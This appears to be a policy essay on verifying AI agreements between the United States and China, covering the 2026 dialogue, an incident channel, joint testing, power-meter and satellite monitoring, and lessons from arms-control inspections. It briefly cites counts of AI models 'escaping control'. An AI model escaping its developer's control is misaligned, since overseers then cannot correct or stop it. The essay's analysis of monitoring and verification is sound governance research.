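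Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks of joint research between rivals. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. They assess verification methods, shared protocols, shared infrastructure and model evaluations against these risks, and judge verification research and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation.

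A method for confirming how much computing a training run used only checks a claim the developer has already made, so it is unlikely to help anyone build a better model. Protocols mostly contain information that all the parties know. But shared computers can do almost any work, including harmful work. Evaluations of whether a model would help someone make biological or nuclear weapons can involve state secrets.

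A partner in verification research could build a hidden flaw into the tools and later use it to fake compliance. To reduce this risk, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people to find flaws.

This ranking counts against the idea that rivals should start with harmless civilian systems. Harack and colleagues thought that agreements to pool resources would be the easiest to verify, but pooling computers is riskier than studying verification directly. Governments might therefore find it easier to begin with research that is openly about security. But such research has no civilian users to defend its budget when political interest fades.

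Some Chinese and Western scholars are already working on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss how to turn broad AI governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how the United States and China could develop methods that both would trust. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

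Two of the newer paper's twelve authors, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the earlier paper, so the two papers are not independent support for verification research. The newer paper matters more as a joint text, much as the early work of the Group of Scientific Experts mattered mainly because rivals had agreed on it. But that group reported to a disarmament conference, while this paper is the work of scholars and does not commit any government.

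Chinese and American articles have separately proposed similar ideas. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, along with tests that third parties can repeat. Cryptography could prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing the model's weights. An article in the American publication Lawfare proposes that, under a US–China treaty, one country would run agreed code on its private data and the other could confirm the result without seeing the data.

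### The US–China talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risks then lapsed for two years, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

China's foreign ministry announced a new dialogue after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, listed talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's main achievements and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had not issued a statement matching Beijing's, and warned that doubts about intent, access and verification could undermine the talks.

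In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. This is apparently the appeal that Amodo dates to 28 July. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, wanted the presidents to use their September meeting to start giving efforts to control AI more time to catch up with its abilities.

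The two governments held their first session in September, about four months after the Beijing visit, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese announcement of the resulting incident channel and November dialogue, mentions neither pacing nor verification. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026)).

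Both governments sent mixed signals in November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, but that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). The Straits Times also reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The same day, when asked about an American AI supply-chain pact with nine other countries, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups (China News Service, 2026).

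Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump for more cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. But Trump also told the wider summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026).

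It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions one. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the session in the Chinese magazine Caixin as due that month. The presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

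The dialogue began less than two weeks after American agencies, on 8 September, accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on those models' answers. This is only modest evidence that the dialogue can withstand friction, because both governments give up little by talking. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip limits and an unfinished tariff deal to put more strain on relations. Since the dialogue began inside the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. The Group of Scientific Experts had its own technical mandate, which gave it some protection from such quarrels.

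### An incident channel

The incident channel is the only candidate that Washington and Beijing have formally agreed to run together. A model that escapes its developer's control or helps criminals attack computer networks could harm both countries, and an early warning would help the country that had not yet noticed. Neither can get that warning alone, so the channel does well on civilian benefit.

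Most of the details were still missing in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security.

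Huxiu recounts a CNN report of an incident that shows why that question is hard. In the spring of 2026, an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting intelligence report wrongly said that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and American forces were already preparing to board it when a senior analyst rejected the report. China would badly want to hear about an error like this, but the American military would have strong reasons not to disclose it. Huxiu suspects that the incident led to the channel, but its only evidence is that CNN published the story two days before the September talks. Neither government has linked the incident to the channel.

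Published counts of AI incidents vary widely. Huxiu cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 362 AI safety incidents in all of 2025, and a British research group, which counted 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026 alone. Incidents may have become more common, but the two counts also cover different things. At the July rate, a channel that carried every case would handle about ten a day, so both sides would need to agree on which cases deserve an urgent message.

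Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the November China-US dialogue on AI to define major risks and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information. It also proposed consequences for failing to report. Without notifications, it argued, nobody can build a record of cases or learn how the risks develop. Seismologists needed a catalogue of earthquakes for much the same reason.

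*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes a fuller design. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, covering military and civilian incidents. The two sides would introduce the system in phases and review incidents together. The design follows an existing forum where the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea.

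Chinese scholars attach conditions to cooperation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods but says China would not accept risk frameworks that the United States defined alone. Cai also warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, cloud services or scientific exchange. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping framework for cooperation is unrealistic and prefers narrow projects such as incident channels.

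The incident-notification channel is weak groundwork for verification. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes it as a confidence-building measure because it restrains neither country and has no means of verification or enforcement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. If one side sends no alerts, it may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or hidden them. Abiri says that notification helps only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

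The two sides could fix some of this by sending practice alerts at random times and publishing how long the replies took, as the seismic trials measured late and missing messages. They could also report every month, even when nothing had happened, so that nobody mistook a broken channel for a lack of incidents. These steps would test the channel and the people running it, but they would not reveal hidden training.

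### Testing the same models

National AI institutes already test models together, though the established examples involve friendly governments. The American and British institutes have run joint exercises, and an international network of institutes has carried out a pilot using British and Singaporean software. Bessent expects something more limited from the dialogue with China, an exchange of good practice. This would fall under protocols, an area of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues consider easier than joint evaluations.

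A joint test could start with a model whose weights are public, so that nobody has to reveal secrets. Institutes in both countries would run the same questions with the same settings, score the answers separately and compare the results. Where the scores differed, they would look for the cause, as the seismic data centres had to do when their event lists disagreed in 1991.

Both countries have a practical reason to take part, because people in each use the other's models. According to Huxiu, Chinese models handle about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But an institute can test a foreign model without permission if its weights are public, so the main benefit of working together is agreeing on how to test.

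These tests would help verify a rule that developers must evaluate models before release, but they would help much less with a limit on computing. They could still help with such a limit if the institutes ran one model on both American and Chinese chips and recorded how much the results usually differ for harmless reasons. Inspectors would need to know this before they reran declared work.

The safest subjects for joint tests are also the least urgent. Two institutes could compare how reliably a model translates medical instructions without much worry, but governments care more about whether it can help somebody make a weapon, and the best questions for testing that are themselves sensitive. Xiao's suggestion of parallel exercises partly addresses this problem, because each side could run its own dangerous tests and share only the method or a summary.

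Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also prefers a limited approach, "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). But if each country only tests its own models, neither gains experience checking the other's results, and the two countries are not operating a shared system.

### Pooled records of power use

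American and Chinese grid operators could pool recordings from their own meters and jointly study how large data centres disturb the power supply. Kimpson and colleagues needed at least two readings a second to detect the periodic pattern of AI training. If each of the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers sent readings at that rate, with two bytes per reading, together they would produce about 34 megabytes a day, roughly a thousandth of what the nuclear monitoring network carries.

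The operators could begin cautiously, as the seismologists did. Each country would first send a daily summary of energy used, the largest swing in power and how often the swings repeated. Later, each could request short recordings of unusual events. Removing site names and waiting several months before sharing would protect companies while keeping the recordings good enough for developing methods.

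Power recordings are close to what an AI monitoring network would need, but they lack labels showing what the chips were doing. Some operators would have to supply those labels, and at least a few sites would have to let outsiders confirm them.

The case for sharing is also weaker than it was for earthquakes. The American and Chinese grids are not connected, so a fault in one does not spread to the other, and each country has plenty of its own data centres to study. Engineers would still gain from seeing rare faults and unfamiliar equipment, but they could do most of their work without a rival's help.

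### A jointly run data centre

A shared data centre could supply the missing labels, because its operators would know what every chip was doing. It might, for example, have 1,000 chips in a country that both sides accept, and run climate models, medical research and ordinary AI work. Engineers from both sides would install the power meters, network taps and other instruments, and each side would keep a full copy of the recordings.

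Such a site would produce 24,000 chip-hours of recordings a day, about 170 times the combined total of the three studies that had measured real chips. The site would be too small to help either side much in the race to build leading models. The teams could take turns hiding a training job among the scientific work while the other tried to find it. That would give them the adversarial practice that the Geneva seismic trials lacked.

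High costs can lead rival states to share scientific equipment. The United States and Russia run the International Space Station together, and rival powers are jointly building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. Bucknall and colleagues mention both projects but note that ITER is nine years behind schedule. A data centre delayed that long would open with obsolete chips, and inspectors would learn little from its recordings about the machines then in use.

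American export rules are a more immediate obstacle. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The H200 might be good enough, since researchers have already used it to test ways of recognising training. But the November restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, so a joint site would probably need an exemption. Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200s while it developed its own chips. Monitors would need recordings from those chips too, and Chinese companies might not want American engineers measuring them.

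The partners would also have to guard against each other, since one could misuse the computers or plant a hidden flaw in the software. Bucknall and colleagues think sharing offers some protection, because each partner can more easily notice what the other is doing on a common system. Limiting the site to declared jobs from a public list would also help, though it would make the centre less attractive to scientists with confidential data.

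This candidate would produce the best data of the five but is probably the hardest to start. A site built only for verification research would be simpler to run than a scientific centre, but it would have few users of its own and would be easier to close after a change of government.

### Open satellite tracking

Grid planners, local governments and investors can already use Epoch AI's satellite-based estimates of large data centres. American and Chinese analysts could make this a joint project by making separate estimates for the same sites from the same images, publishing both sets of figures and explaining any large differences.

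Very little of this would expose secrets, because satellites can photograph the buildings whether or not the owners agree. For the same reason, neither government needs the other's help. Working together would produce a common set of figures, like the fallout maps of the 1950s, which other countries could use without relying on American or Chinese intelligence. It would also be cheap, and a university in each country could begin without negotiations between governments.

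Once governments had an agreement, they could use satellite estimates to decide where to ask for meters or inspections, but the estimates could not replace instruments on site.

### The "Global AI Monitoring Network"

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the Uppsala University team that studied inspections in 33 treaties, combine several of these sources in one design. The main layer of their "Global AI Monitoring Network" would continuously collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and readings volunteered by companies. Inspectors would visit a site if the data showed something odd or a member state asked, and would routinely visit the largest facilities. A new organisation would run the network and work with industry under arrangements modelled on those of the body that polices the chemical weapons ban.

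The team assumes that a treaty already exists and explicitly leaves aside whether the United States and China would accept one. Its plan therefore describes what the candidates above could lead to, rather than a system that would come first. Parts of it could still start before a treaty. Grid data and voluntary readings would need only willing operators. Export records would be harder to share while Washington uses export controls against China, and patterns of cloud use could reveal companies' customers.

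The boldest feature is that an unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger an inspection, without any government having to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states rarely demand inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. The test ban treaty, by contrast, leaves accusations to governments and requires 30 votes for an inspection.

An automatic trigger would need very reliable instruments. Even at the daily false-alarm rate of 0.1% that Kimpson and colleagues reached in simulations, power meters at 99 sites would cause about 36 needless inspections a year. In 1963, Washington and Moscow could not agree whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Requiring two kinds of evidence before sending inspectors would reduce the number of needless inspections but make a real violation easier to miss.

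The team identifies other limits. Chips that train medical models can also train cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge what a system can do as well as what equipment is present. Procedures would need constant revision, because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. Inspectors at existing arms control bodies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A joint network would have to recruit in the same labour market long before it had a treaty's authority or budget.

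A shared network would also depend on national agencies to collect honest data. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that Chinese regulators may not always have the independence, power or incentives to uphold even national law. It offers China's civil nuclear industry as a more hopeful precedent. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work there alongside two Chinese agencies, both part of ministries led by the Communist Party. Those inspections rest on a treaty, so they show that China can work with outside inspectors once it has agreed to them, but not that it would admit them without an agreement.

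## What monitoring reveals besides compliance

A government that lets in a rival's instruments usually reveals more than whether it is keeping an agreement. Arms races are expensive for both sides, and a state could prove it was complying with a limit on weapons by letting inspectors look everywhere. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main reason states so rarely agree to such limits is that inspections would also expose their weaknesses.

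### The least and the most a state can show

The model has two states. One could secretly arm, and the other monitors it and could respond by attacking or building weapons of its own. The monitored state will keep a deal if:

d × [p + t × (1 − p)] × S ≥ d × p × G − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, G is how much better off the cheater would be if it succeeded than if its rival punished it, and k is the cost of trying. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war. The cheater loses its share of that value if the effort succeeds, because the new weapons become known, or if the effort is unfinished and the monitors detect it, which has probability t. The weight both states give the future relative to the present is d, which is slightly below 1.

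If p = 0.1, k = 0.1, d = 0.9, S = 1 and G = 6, the condition holds when t is at least 0.43. The monitors therefore need at least a 43% chance of noticing an unfinished effort in each period.

A second condition concerns what the monitoring state might do with the information it gains:

d × W(t) + R ≤ T

T is the total value of lasting peace, which is 10 in this example. W(t) is what the monitoring state could expect from a war or arms race, given what it has learned. R is the value of the current period plus what the monitored state could expect if it expelled the monitors and then armed. If the left side is greater than T, peace is not worth enough to satisfy both states, and one will break the deal.

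With R = 3.24, W(t) can be at most about 7.5. Suppose W(t) is 7 when the monitoring state learns nothing and rises in proportion to t.

| How much perfect monitoring adds to W | Lowest t that deters cheating | Highest t that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.51 | Barely |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.26 | No |

These numbers are illustrative and leave out the effect of exposure on S and G, which would raise the lowest t somewhat. In the last row, no level of transparency is acceptable, because monitoring good enough to deter cheating would give the monitoring state too much to exploit. If monitoring exposed nothing useful, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find in an online appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

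Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Many disputes were about Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security service that both protected him and was in charge of hiding weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

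A neutral inspectorate could in principle see everything and report only whether a state was complying. But having an international organisation run the inspections does not remove the fear of spying if a rival can get inside it, as the United Nations inspections in Iraq showed.

The test ban fits the model less well. Khrushchev did fear what inspectors would see, but the superpowers kept testing for more than twenty years after seismologists could do most of the monitoring from far away. In the model, an arms race is a burden both sides would like to avoid, whereas both governments wanted the new warheads that testing gave them. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role and argues that social unrest or a change of leadership can make agreements possible.

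Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that monitors never mistake compliance for cheating. They say a few false alarms would not change their results much, but frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain. This is a concern for AI agreements because the available sensors still raise false alarms.

### Where seismology and AI computing fit

How much monitors need to see, and how much they see by accident, depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology (integration). Monitors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a closer look reveals more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

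| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

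Nuclear material shows why integration matters. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not mention a wider military risk.

American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so verifying a ban would have required close inspection. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that such inspections could create an unacceptable risk by revealing information about other American systems.

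Vaynman and Volpe did not classify seismology, and they left out microprocessors because these are only components of weapons. By their criteria, nuclear testing would belong with long-range missiles, except for very small tests, because larger explosions look different from earthquakes and states test at a few isolated sites. Seismology scores low on both features, since a station that records earthquakes also records nuclear tests but has few other uses. This overlap does little harm because the station reveals few other secrets.

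AI computing belongs in the worst group because civilian and military work can run on the same chips, and one data centre may serve shops, scientists and an intelligence agency. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail for this reason. They suggest limiting how states use such technologies instead of what they possess, although a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

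A cap on large training runs would avoid part of the problem, because inspectors could ignore whether a run had a military purpose. They would need to tell training from inference, which instruments can partly do. They would still be taking readings in buildings where many other people's work is running.

Governments might be able to change that, because a technology can move from one group to another. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union was using the same rockets and launch sites for its missile and space programmes. By the early 1970s it kept missiles in hardened silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known sites, and the superpowers agreed on missile limits. Vaynman and Volpe credit this separation for the agreement, while Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space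 facilities by 1962, which supports the first explanation, but both changes probably helped.

If separation did matter, governments could make an AI agreement easier by requiring developers to do large training runs in buildings with no other customers. But developers could then no longer switch chips between training and serving customers as demand changed.

### Whether a civilian start is harmless

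A seismic recording shows almost nothing about how a bomb works. The CTBTO can therefore send raw recordings to all its member states, and nobody has to trust an intermediary to remove secrets first.

A network for monitoring AI probably could not share its raw data freely. According to Daley, checking a training run could show a rival how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Records of cloud use could also identify customers, and traffic between chips could show how a developer divides a model among them.

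Monitoring civilian facilities can also reveal information of military value. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of inspecting a civilian drone factory to check that it is not making armed drones. The inspectors would also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, and which factories to attack. A rival would learn similar things about a country's computing from a survey of its civilian data centres.

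Even the pooled power recordings that grid operators might share could reveal when a data centre's owner was training models. Removing site names would not always prevent this. Few data centres draw more than 200 megawatts, and satellite images show where they are, so an analyst could sometimes match a recording to its site.

Starting with civilian monitoring is therefore harmless only if the instruments record little of value or the site holds few secrets. A joint data centre that ran only publicly listed jobs could meet that standard. But because it would have no secrets, it would not test the hardest problem, which is whether monitors can protect them.

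To test what monitoring reveals besides compliance, each team could hide an invented customer list or training schedule among its real work, and the other could try to recover it from the monitoring data. Daley similarly recommends testing how much a system leaks when a rival asks repeated questions or combines the system's answers with other sources. The results might also help defend a project politically. The uproar over the Cox Report ended the American laboratory exchange with China without proof that the exchange had leaked anything.

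The hosts would also need to know about any security purpose from the start. Those who hosted the American seismographs of the 1960s may not have known.

### Daley's three warnings

In August 2026 Daley drew three warnings from the history of arms control. The first is that evidence of compliance comes from the same place as secrets, as Coe and Vaynman also argue. The second is that better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. Even a series of brief summaries might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. The third is that governments decide politically how much verification is enough, so opponents of an agreement can use any remaining doubt against it.

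Daley's main claim is that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying shares less data, which makes its rival more doubtful. Critics in the rival country then demand closer monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitor could therefore make an agreement less likely.

There is good evidence that fear of spying makes states restrict access. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then decided it could not accept the same inspections itself.

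The evidence that doubt leads to ever greater demands is mixed. In the 1999 US Senate debate, opponents of the test ban did argue that small tests could be hidden. But in the early 1960s the United States cut its demand from twenty inspections a year to seven, partly because seismology had improved. In missile negotiations, it also dropped its demand for inspections at any time and place and accepted narrower ones.

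In Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis software would raise t, because monitors could detect more cheating with the same data. It would also raise W, because they could extract more secrets. If both effects grew in proportion, the monitored state could hand over less data and be no worse off than before. Better analysis would reduce the chances of a deal only if software improved faster at finding secrets than at finding violations.

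In seismology, better software mostly helped find violations, because the recordings contained few secrets. For AI, nobody has measured whether better software would do more to find violations or to reveal secrets, and Daley gives no figures. The argument that it would reveal secrets is strongest for stored data. Inspectors can use a 2026 recording to check compliance that year, but a rival that keeps a copy can search it for secrets with much better software in 2036.

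Daley therefore wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability" and says nobody knows whether it would work for large AI systems against a determined state.

### CargoScan and other narrow sensors

One way to protect secrets is to build an instrument that records very little. The best example comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.

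The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled a banned missile, the SS-20, and was still assembling a permitted one, the SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The Americans could tell them apart by the length of the second stage, which *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the inspections, gives as 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25.

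American inspectors could not enter the factory, but they installed CargoScan at its gate. This X-ray system measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage while the missile stayed in its railcar. The inspectors could also have a canister opened and look inside eight times a year.

In 1989, the two governments added detailed rules in their *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. The host could examine the equipment and watch the inspectors install, test and use it. If a device could do anything unconnected with the treaty, the inspectors had to take it out of the country.

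CargoScan still caused a serious dispute. In early 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of its data on magnetic tape, its operating procedures and the safety of its X-rays. In March three missile railcars left without being scanned, and the American secretary of state protested. Experts from both countries met at the factory and agreed on changes, and the system was scanning railcars by the end of the month. CargoScan therefore worked on real missiles under a treaty, but only after the two sides had agreed what would happen to the data.

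Researchers at Argonne, an American national laboratory, later tried to reveal even less. Their device, which came from civilian research on nuclear reactors, shone a weak beam of gamma rays through a missile and measured how much got through at a few agreed points. Dickerman, Doerner and colleagues explain in *New Radiation Hodoscope Developments for Arms Control Treaty Verification* that they placed the detectors to avoid the inside of the rocket motor and the joints between stages. They counted rays for only a minute because a longer count could reveal more than the inspection needed.

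The team tested the device on the first stage of an American Peacekeeper missile, with sand in place of fuel and layers of other materials to imitate a canister and railcar. The signal fell by a factor of about five at the edge of the missile, enough to locate the edge clearly. The test succeeded, but it used a mock-up, so it is weaker evidence than CargoScan's use under a treaty.

A similar approach has worked on a real warhead. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues held a portable detector against a missile launch tube on a Soviet warship (*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, 1990). They identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons, without learning the details of the warhead's design.

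All three methods relied on a simple physical difference, such as the length of a missile stage or the presence of plutonium. Training and inference are harder to tell apart physically. The closest equivalent for AI may be Scher and Thiergart's proposal to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, because inspectors would not need to read the data those connections carry.

### Filters for AI data

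Where a sensor has to record a lot, it could process the data on site and send only the result. For example, a device beside a chip could measure its electric current, decide whether the chip was training a model and report only "yes" or "no". Kimpson's program for one H200 chip detected every episode of hidden training in a day of test recordings, so the classification can work on a small scale. Nobody has shown that such a device could keep the host's secrets from a hostile state while the host was trying to fool the device.

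Local processing protects the host's secrets but makes mistakes and omissions harder for others to find. In the Geneva seismic trial of 1991, the national reports left out several hundred signals, which data centres found only because they could request the recordings.

The device could also sign its summaries digitally. Digital signatures already work for routine monitoring at IMS stations, but they do not hide what the data reveal.

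Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, might let an operator prove that a training run stayed below a limit without disclosing the model. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that these results do not show a whole monitoring system could resist a state. The proof would also not cover computing that the operator left out of its records.

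Each side would still have to trust the hardware. To address this, the INF rules had the inspecting side bring three radiation detectors. The host chose one to buy and had thirty days to decide whether to allow that type of device in certain inspections. It could also partly dismantle the other two, as long as they still worked afterwards. Since the inspecting side did not know which detector the host would choose, hiding a spying function in any of them would have been risky.

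Joint construction could build on that practice, but no American–Chinese team is known to have built AI monitoring hardware. American and Russian weapons laboratories have studied the requirements for devices that would examine a warhead and reveal only an agreed result, but that is far from a working AI monitor. An AI monitor that contained an advanced chip would be much harder to check than a radiation detector, because the chip has billions of parts and new software can change what it does. A simple meter that could measure only power would be easier for both sides to take apart and understand.
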